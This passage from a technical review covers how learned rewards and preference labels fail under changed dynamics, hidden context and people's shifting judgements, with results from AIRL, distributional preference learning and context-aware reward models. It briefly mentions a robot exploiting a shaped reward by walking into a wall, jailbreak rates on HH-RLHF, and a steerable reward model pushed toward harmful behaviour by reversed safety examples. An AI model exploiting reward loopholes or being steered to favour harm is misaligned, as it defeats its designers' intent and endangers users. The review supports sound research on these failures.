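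That inference is easy to make in the three-state example. Suppose the middle state now leads back to the common state instead of to the goal. The rewards are still 0, −1 and 20, but the policy can no longer reach the goal. The middle state's value relative to the common state falls from 16.8 to −1, and people who chose it almost every time would now choose it 27% of the time.

The inference assumes people know about the change. An owner who wrongly believes the door is still locked will keep preferring the key. Such a label records a belief about the door, and the designer would not endorse it.

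Value also depends on the policy, so the right label can change even in a fixed environment. The choice model in *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that people understand what will happen under the policy they are judging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partly finished answer by imagining how it will continue, and that their preference may reverse if they expect a worse continuation. For example, the opening of an ambitious proof is promising only if the language model can finish it. Training that makes the language model more capable could therefore change the correct label for the same opening.

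### Shaped rewards

Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, offers more direct evidence about changed dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result about reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. Adding a bonus of the following form never changes the best policy:

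$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. If we ignore the discount, a step to a state where $\Phi$ is 5 higher adds a bonus of 5, and the step back subtracts 5, so a robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Demonstrations from one environment therefore fit the true reward and all its shaped versions equally well.

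The bonus causes problems when the reward model stores it by state and action. Suppose walking north from the hall leads to a doorway where $\Phi$ is 5 higher. The reward model may learn that walking north from the hall is worth 5. If a wall later blocks the way, the robot can keep walking into it and score 5 each time. A bonus calculated from the state the robot actually reached would still be harmless.

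The advantage is a shaped reward that measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. With the door locked, fetching the key has an advantage of 0 and leaving it has an advantage of −2. With the door open, these advantages are −1 and 0. Fu and colleagues show that their method learns the advantage if the reward can depend freely on state and action. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that standard preference learning also recovers the advantage if people judge actions by how far they fall short of the best. Unlike using value, using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policy in the original environment. It may not do so after the dynamics change, as the key example shows.

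### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues propose making the learned reward a function of the state alone. They prove that, under three conditions, such a reward equals the true reward plus a constant and so transfers to any dynamics. The true reward must also depend only on the state, the learned reward must lead to the expert's policy in the training environment, and the dynamics must link all the states. Two states are linked if a robot could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

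Leaving out the action does not by itself stop a reward model from learning value, because value is also a function of the state alone. Marklund and colleagues use a similar chain of links to prove that the reward model learns value. Whether value can be ruled out as the reward depends on the data. In the three-state example, an expert goes through the middle state to the goal. If value were the reward, the best policy would be to stop in the middle, so the expert's path rules value out, while a choice between two single steps does not.

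Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, while the policy learns to be mistaken for the expert. The classifier's score for a step has two parts:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The network $g$ learns the reward, and $h$ learns the shaping. If actions have predictable effects and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant. The designer then discards $h$ and trains a new policy on $g$ in the new environment.

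In the first transfer experiment, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. It had to go left around a wall during training and right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led the point to the goal. AIRL with a reward based on state and action encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. A policy that copied the expert's behaviour scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL, an earlier inverse reinforcement learning method, scored about −40 (higher is better).

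The second experiment used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward turned the ant to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The copied policy scored −58.8 and GAN-GCL about −44. The learned reward therefore transferred, but the policy trained on it scored less than half the 315.5 of a policy trained on the true reward.

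Leaving the action out of the reward can also lower performance when training and testing conditions are the same. On a half-cheetah whose body did not change, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward based on state and action but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward cannot penalize an action itself, for example for the energy it uses.

In both transfer experiments, the true reward was the same before and after the change. A reward model that had learned the means failed, while one that had come closer to learning the ends did much better. This supports the inference from Marklund and colleagues' theorems, although the data were demonstrations rather than people's preferences.

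### Later tests of transfer

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out a flaw in the 2017 theorem, which is that dynamics can meet the linking condition while AIRL still fails to recover the reward up to a constant. It proposes a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities between states instead. Under this condition, if a quantity assigned to each state is expected to stay the same after a step from any state, it must be equal in all states. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that this condition holds naturally when there are many states. However, buildings and robot bodies are far from random, so a designer would still need to check that it holds.

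*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, rewards that explain behaviour equally well under one set of dynamics can have different optimal policies under another. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on the next state, which Fu and colleagues do not allow.

Another approach is to collect demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics. If the expert fetches a key when the door is locked but leaves it when the door is open, the key was only a means. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that demonstrations under two sets of dynamics can be enough for the learned reward to transfer to any dynamics, but the two must differ sufficiently. In the paper's counterexample, actions have no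 effect in one environment and hardly any in the other, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains the demonstrations from both almost perfectly. That reversed reward then leads to bad behaviour in a third environment where actions matter. With demonstrations from only one environment, the paper can guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics.

The test used a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in two other settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

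In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 randomly generated environments. They then measured how far each learner's policies fell short of the best possible in the worst of 1,000 new environments. The table shows this shortfall multiplied by 100; lower is better.

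| Source of the demonstrations | Environments that differ evenly | Environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Each environment in turn, learning a reward | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The most informative environment each time, learning a reward | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, learning a reward worked slightly worse than copying the expert's behaviour. Learned rewards transferred better than copied behaviour only when the demonstrations came from varied dynamics, although better transfer is the usual argument for learning rewards.

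In a separate test with mazes, the learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes that nobody could solve. When walls block every goal but leave the other squares open, no square is a means to reach a goal, so the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward. In a solvable maze, squares near a goal would have looked attractive.

These tests used simulated experts who acted according to one fixed reward, in small environments where the researchers could list every state. They provide little evidence about settings with camera images or people who misunderstand their surroundings. *CRED* (2026) applies the idea to preferences. It chooses the environments in which to question people, because an environment's dynamics limit which behaviour is possible and what that behaviour can reveal.

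### Asking about ends

A designer might avoid the problem by asking people only about outcomes. The robot and key example has four: in the room with the key (worth 2), in the room without it (3), outside with it (−1) and outside without it (0). These values are the same whether the door is locked or open, so the concept shift disappears.

But the robot never gets into a locked room without the key, so the labelled data would contain no example of the robot in the room without the key, which is the best outcome in the open house. The designer could assume that the rewards for the room and the key add up. Being in the room is worth 3 more than being outside when the robot has the key, so it should also be worth 3 more when the robot doesn't. That happens to be right here, but the designer can't confirm it from the labels. Without this assumption, the designer has to stage the missing outcome,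 or describe it and trust people to imagine it correctly.

The outcome must also be an end. The owner probably wants the robot in the room to do something, perhaps fetch a glass, which would make being in the room another means. Following a task to its real end may take months, and a verdict at that point gives little information about which of a thousand steps helped. People label short recordings because they are quick to judge, but value has the most influence in short recordings.

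In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose keeping the short recordings and fitting both a reward function and a value function $V$ to them. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly but prefers a recording in which it moves away, to the left edge of a grid. The person wrongly believes that the robot will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would assign a high reward to the left edge. The two-function method can attribute the mistake to $V$ and leave the reward correct. The designer then keeps only the reward function and uses reinforcement learning to compute the value under the new dynamics.

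A reward function recovered in this way provably expresses the person's preferences over whole futures, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. The method also works if people ignore the future altogether. But the proof assumes that all the choices rest on the same beliefs about how the future will unfold, so a designer who mixed labels from locked and open houses without recording whether the door was locked would violate that assumption.

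The labels must also separate reward from value. Comparing single steps from the same state can't do this, because the starting reward cancels and only value remains. If two recordings end in the same state, value cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. A designer therefore needs recordings that take different routes to the same state, or that differ in length. With limited and noisy choices, some value will probably remain in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a perfect separation is possible, and in their three-state example even a very small amount of value in the reward can produce the worst policy.

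## Preferences that reverse when unrecorded context changes

The missing fact in the key example, the locked door, was about the house, but a missing fact can also be about the person reading the answer. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a script keeps crashing. One answer names the faulty line, and the other explains the fault step by step. Experts prefer the terse answer 90% of the time and novices prefer it 20% of the time, but the reward model's only inputs are the question and the answer.

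### Experts and novices

If 80% of the labellers are experts, the share of labels that favour the terse answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward that is 1.15 higher for the terse answer. If only 20% of the chatbot's users are experts, the share who prefer the terse answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.34, so it should score 0.66 lower than the detailed one. This reversal is concept shift for a reward model that doesn't take the reader as an input, even though no expert or novice has changed their mind.

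If the designer recorded each labeller's expertise, reweighting works. Experts make up 20% of users and 80% of labellers, so each expert label gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each novice label gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The weighted share is 0.34, which is correct. However, reweighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 labels to about 308.

Reweighting requires knowing only what proportion of users are experts. But it produces one ranking for everybody, so the chatbot gives every user the detailed answer, which 66% of them prefer. If information about which users are experts is also available, a reward model that takes expertise as an input can favour the terse answer only for experts, and 82% of users then get the answer they prefer.

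Neither method helps with a group that gave no labels. Suppose the users are 20% experts, 50% novices and 30% children, and no child labelled anything. The weight for children would be 0.3/0, which is undefined. Experts and novices contribute 0.28 to the share who prefer the terse answer, and children could add anything from 0 to 0.30. The total could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.58, so the designer can't tell which answer most users prefer. As with the vacuum robot's clock, recording the context turns this concept shift into a covariate shift, but reweighting can correct it only for contexts in which people gave labels.

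The correction also assumes that expert labellers choose as expert users would. An expert paid by the hour to compare answers may be more patient than an expert user whose website is down.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) apply this kind of correction to real people. They had 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models in pairs. They recorded age, ethnicity and politics, estimated how preferences differed between groups, and then averaged the groups' preferences, weighted by census proportions, a method called post-stratification. Age made the largest difference. One model, magistral-medium-2506, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

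Census weights can correct age imbalances within the two countries, but they can't account for countries where nobody took part. Participants also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have judged different conversations. Some of the difference between age groups could therefore be covariate shift rather than disagreement about the same answers.

### What a pooled reward model learns

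Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe such cases with a utility function $u(a,z)$. Here $a$ is what the reward model takes as input, $z$ is the hidden context, and utility is another name for the target reward. The chance that a label favours $a$ over $b$ is

$$p(a,b) = E_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 if $u(a,z)$ is higher than $u(b,z)$, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The average runs over the contexts in which people gave labels. The hidden context can be the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, the day of the week or a lapse in judgement. Once $z$ is complete, the choice is certain. The one expert label in ten that favours the detailed answer must therefore reflect some further part of $z$, such as tiredness.

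Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the number of wins that the reward model predicts for each answer must equal the number it actually gets:

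$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Add ½ to both sides, for the comparison of $a$ with itself. The left side is then the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. (The published proof also covers fits with a penalty on large rewards.)

This is majority rule when there are only two answers, but with three it can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of labellers rank a terse answer first, a detailed one second and a chatty one third, while 40% rank them detailed, chatty, terse. Most labellers prefer terse to detailed, but the terse answer has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins and the detailed one has 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the reward model puts the detailed answer first. Without the chatty answer in the data, it would put the terse one first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on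 which other answers people compared, as it did in the cycle that Munos and colleagues described. Labellers can also exploit this. If the 60% pretended to prefer chatty to detailed, the detailed answer would fall to 0.8 wins and the terse answer, their favourite, would come first.

Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of the customers who give feedback have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Suppose 80% have high incomes, and leaving the grant out is worth 1 to each of them, while including it is worth 10 to each low-income student. The average utility is 2 for including it and 0.8 for leaving it out, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out, because 80% of labels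 favour that.

If including the grant were worth only 0.5 to a low-income student, the labels would be the same, but leaving it out would have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues theoretically that recording how long people take to choose can restore the missing information, even for people absent from the training data, though they still have to supply some comparisons of their own.

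### Helpful labels mixed with harmless ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Labellers picked the more helpful and honest answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the labeller's criterion as input, so the criterion is a hidden context.

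The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had a safe answer and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The researchers also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

They compared standard preference learning with their own method, distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, every answer has a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and training fits

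$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Answers that attract contradictory labels get a large variance, which does not disappear with more data. A second, "categorical" version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed utility values. The risk-averse variants score each answer near the bottom of its range, at the first percentile.

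| Method | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

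The reward model trained on harmless labels alone avoided nearly all the jailbreaks but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. On jailbreaks, DPL by itself did slightly worse than standard training. The improvement came from risk aversion, which lowers the score of answers that are good under one objective and bad under the other. These results are for reward models only, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

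DPL can also estimate how much hidden context matters overall. Its $r^2$ is the share of the variation in utility that the answers account for, and the rest is due to hidden context. The normal version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpful labels, 0.77 for the harmless ones and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest $r^2$ for the combined labels, but a single value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from the harmless labels in the other.

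In the crashing script example, DPL could show that people disagree about the terse answer, but not that experts are the ones who like it. When the share of experts changes, its distributions become as outdated as a single score would. Risk aversion also penalises disagreement regardless of who is right, so it could lower the score of an answer about Pell Grants as well as one about weapons.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, argue that DPL doesn't capture which preferences belong to the same people. If half the people dislike the first step of a robot's route and half dislike the second, DPL produces the same ranges whether one half dislikes both steps or each half dislikes a different one. Their alternative keeps a set of complete reward functions. It starts with random candidates, shuffles the labelled preferences,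 and goes through them one by one, each time discarding the remaining candidates that get the preference wrong, unless all of them do. Different shuffles favour different groups, so repeating this with small random changes to the candidates can find a reward function for each group, even if nobody recorded who belonged to it.

A designer could then use a few of a new user's choices to pick a reward function from the set. But the supporting theorem assumes labels without noise, because a labelling mistake can look like another group's opinion. The preferences of a group that never labelled anything also do not affect the selection.

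### Reasonable preference reversals

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the reward model the context as written input. They built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset so that a reward model could succeed on it only by using the context. Each item has one prompt, two good answers and two contexts that lead to opposite preferences.

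GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, starting from about 42,000 varied prompts with no single correct answer. For each prompt, it proposed two specific criteria and wrote one answer to suit each criterion. The criteria had to be reasonable and could not simply be opposites, such as "short" and "long". For example, for a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the economic impact on the food industry.

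The language model then checked each item and rejected those that failed any of five requirements. For the remaining items, it wrote scenarios that imply each criterion without stating it. For example, the essay might be for a nutrition class or a business competition. Another round of checks left 10,167 paired items for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts shared between the two sets.

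Each pair of answers appears twice, once with each answer preferred, so no method can beat 50% without the context. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The people judged a sample of 100.

| Judge | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
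| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| People | – | 97 | 95 |

Before fine-tuning, every model did much worse when given a scenario, from which it had to infer what a person in that situation would want, than when given a criterion that stated what to reward. Fine-tuning on the RPR training items and some general preference data nearly removed the difference. Part of this effect may be specific to how GPT-4 Turbo writes such items. On a separate dataset where the context was a set of instructions to the chatbot, fine-tuning raised accuracy by less, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

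The models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers, and added an instruction to give worse answers higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original choices much less than half the time. The Mistral reward model agreed 64.8% of the time, its fine-tuned version 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

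They also invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test items as each user would. The fine-tuned reward model matched 53% of these labels without any information about the user and 80% with a written profile. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices, the reward model matched 64% of the labels with two choices and 76% with 32. For one user whose preferences conflicted with the reward model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31% to 76%. Collecting a few labels from the new context can therefore correct a large error.

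Pitis and colleagues separate two ways of going wrong. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in reward between two answers in the actual context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the reward model's estimate for that context, and let $\hat c$ be the context it assumes. Then

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\leq\; \big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

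The first term is the error that would remain if the reward model had the right context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context. A reward model could score the answers exactly right for experts (a difference of 2.2 in favour of the terse answer) and for novices (1.4 against it), but it would still be off by 3.6 if it treated a novice as an expert.

### Profiles and past choices

More recent tests suggest that reward models have difficulty finding the relevant part of a long context. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined answers from the World Values Survey with invented style preferences to make 288 user profiles. The best reward model picked the right answer 42% of the time without a profile and about 75% with the full profile, which included some 200 statements of values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers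 had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under this condition. The gap still shows that irrelevant facts about a user can keep a model from using the relevant ones.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes the user's need in the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a request that only that answer suits. For example, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation suited to a teenagers' safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked the right answer first 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

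Some personalisation benchmarks do not measure whether models use context. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the highest score was 75.94%, but the main results come from reward models that did not receive the user's profile. They could beat 50% because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. Human judges also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness. Standard reward models performed worse when the researchers gave them raw profiles.

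A direct check is to reverse the context and see whether the predictions reverse too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, did this with reward models that receive a user's past choices as text. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices, so that the text described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. In one case, including the past choices raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, so the models were using them in some way, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

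Their remedy uses each past choice to adjust a small set of the network's parameters. If $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal descriptions of the chosen and rejected answers, the update is

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $v$ is a direction derived from the part of the network that computes the reward. Answers that resemble the chosen one then score higher, and answers that resemble the rejected one score lower. Swapping the labels changes the sign of every update, so in a simplified one-layer analysis the effect on any later comparison reverses exactly. In the experiments, 78% of initially correct predictions changed after the swap, and accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53% to 75%. On a dataset with more varied simulated users, it reached only 61% to 63%. These reward models had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones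 may use text more reliably.

Making the context an input also lets users partly control what the model rewards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that adapts to a few example preferences, and reports that safety examples with reversed preferences could make it favour harmful behaviour. The designer therefore has to decide which contexts may change a ranking.

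### Contexts that nobody listed

These methods all require someone to record the context or collect choices made in it, but nobody can list every relevant context in advance. The best answer about a crashing script might depend on the user's expertise, deadline or screen size, or on whether a colleague will also read it. Even with a complete list, most combinations of facts would have no labels, since twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, and the effect of one fact may depend on another. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that labellers may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone noticing.

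One reply is that a capable language model may not need labels for every context, because its training text contains a great deal about people. Even if no surgeon labelled any data, a model told that the user is a surgeon in the middle of an operation could infer that a short answer is better. This doesn't contradict the argument about the two owners with identical data, because the training text is additional evidence. A designer who relies on that evidence assumes it is accurate for the group in question.

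The evidence on that assumption is mixed. As *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) recounts, Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models given a person's background produced answers that correlated with those of the matching group. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues found large differences between models' opinions and those of American demographic groups, even when they steered the models towards a particular group.

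*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes six models that learned from half the participants in a study and predicted the pairwise choices of the other half. All six predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. The split was random, so both halves should contain the same kinds of people, and the study therefore tests prediction for new individuals but not for kinds of people who gave no labels.

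Better evidence would come from leaving out a whole group. Researchers could fit a reward model to everyone else's labels, describe the missing group in words, and compare the predictions with the group members' actual choices. They should count only the pairs on which the group disagrees with the labellers, since a pooled reward model would get the other pairs right anyway. The group's answers must also be absent from the language model's training text. The reply would have strong support if the predictions came close to those of a reward model fitted to the group's own labels, and did so across many groups, including some whose preferences defy stereotypes.

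Users often don't mention their context, so a second test would have the language model infer it from the conversation. Pitis and colleagues tried something similar on Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned reward model's agreement with people's choices rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also received the person's choice, agreement reached 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge may reveal the choice.

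## People who judge the same case differently later

When a researcher asks the same person to judge the same case twice, covariate shift cannot explain a difference between the answers, because the input has not changed. The difference must come from concept shift or noise, so repeated judgements are the most direct way to measure concept shift.

### The kidney study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, alcoholic drinks per day and past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about 45 hours apart on average. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions; only 132 completed all five.

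Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and of the two patients so that people would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest comparisons, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues asked people the same comparisons repeatedly and measured how often they gave their less common answer. The average ranged from about 6% to 20%, and was lower for the easy comparisons. This rate is lower than the chance that two of a person's answers differ. Someone who independently gives the less common answer 20% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

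The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple decision rule (a logistic model) to each person's answers in each session, then measured how often two sessions' rules agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

The study does not establish how many people changed their rule. It classes 202 of the 404 people as "model unstable", but the cutoff is the median, so half would be classed as unstable however little anyone had changed.

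### Separating change from noise

Some of the changed answers must be slips. Suppose each answer has a probability $e$ of not matching what the person prefers at the time. If the preference stays the same, two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

$$q = 2e(1-e)$$

If $e$ is 0.1, two readings disagree 18% of the time without anyone changing their mind.

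If the preference has reversed, the answers differ when both are correct or both are slips. The probability of that is $1-q$, or 82%. Let $c$ be the share of preferences that reversed and $D$ the share of answers that differ. Then

$$D = (1-c)\,q + c\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{D-q}{1-2q}$$

A disagreement of 26% therefore implies that (0.26 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36), or 12.5%, of preferences changed.

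Slips still account for most of the differing answers in this example, about 16 of the 26 percentage points, and real reversals account for the other 10 (0.125 × 0.82). The formula estimates how many preferences changed but not which ones. If a designer replaced every old label with the new one, most of the labels that changed would come from people whose preference had stayed the same, and those replacements would introduce a slip as often as they removed one.

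The calculation assumes two options, slips that are equally likely on both occasions, and slips that are independent of each other and of any change of mind. Its result is also very sensitive to $e$. With the same 26% disagreement, the share of changed preferences would be about 20% if $e$ were 0.05 and only 1% if $e$ were 0.15.

Researchers can estimate $q$ by asking the same question twice within a few minutes, when people have had little time to change their minds. This works even if people slip more often on some questions than others. However, people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes $q$ too low and $c$ too high. The formula underestimates $c$ if people mainly change their minds about close calls, because slips are also common there and hide more of the real changes.

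### How much of the kidney result is change?

The kidney study collected the data needed for this calculation. Pairs of answers from the same session could provide $q$, and pairs from different sessions could provide $D$, but the published stability score pools the two. We would see about the same instability, 6% to 20%, if nobody changed their mind and people slipped 6% to 20% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability in people's judgments is more than random noise, because it was higher for comparisons that a person found difficult and for people who weighed more facts. But the link with difficulty could also come from random noise, since in the Bradley-Terry model a person with fixed preferences changes their answer most often when two options are nearly equal.

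The falling agreement between fitted rules is better evidence of change, though the correlation is weak. A rule fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ a little from session to session, but that sampling error should not grow with the number of days between sessions. Keswani and colleagues also report that people who were unstable on both measures increasingly shifted the importance they gave to different facts over the sessions. However, that measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up.

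Answers from unstable participants were harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Noise alone could produce these differences, because no model can predict random slips in people's answers.

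In a more informative test, the network was trained on one session and tested on later ones. For the people who were unstable on both measures, the network's errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. Concept shift would cause this, but so would growing carelessness.

### Which judgement is the target

If some of the changes are real, the designer has to decide which judgement the reward model should reproduce. In the kidney study, people with stable answers came to rely more heavily on the fact they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and stopped reading the other facts, in which case the earlier answers are the better target, or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, in which case the later answers are better.

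People often draw on more information when they judge a case again. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings, and fell in 32 of those. Participants explained that they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

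Of the five ratings, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence after five tests on so few people. The policy example is also probably not concept shift. If the policy no longer existed when ChatGPT described it, the person would never have wanted to trust that answer, so the second rating corrects a mistaken label.

The earlier judgement has a strong claim when people make it to bind themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Her first request is pointless if the assistant always follows the latest one, but she has no way to change her mind if it never does.

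A third candidate is the judgement the person would make when rested, informed and given time to think. This gives a reason to discount both a tired answer in the fifth session and a hasty one in the first. But nobody observes this judgement directly, and the designer has to decide which conditions are good for reflection. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out people's inconsistencies to them and asking for their reasons, because choices alone rarely show why someone's judgement changed.

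Another option is to combine the judgements. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Somebody still has to set the weights, and people can't be surveyed now about the values they will hold later.

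For kidney allocation, the reflective judgement seems the best target, since fatigue and inexperience are both foreseeable and neither should affect who gets an organ. For Alice's dinner, it is less obvious that anyone should second-guess her. Slips should not count under any of these positions, so it helps to average several answers from the same period. Giving the newest answers more weight is riskier. It helps the reward model follow a real change, but it wastes good labels if the differences are mostly noise.

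### When the system causes the change

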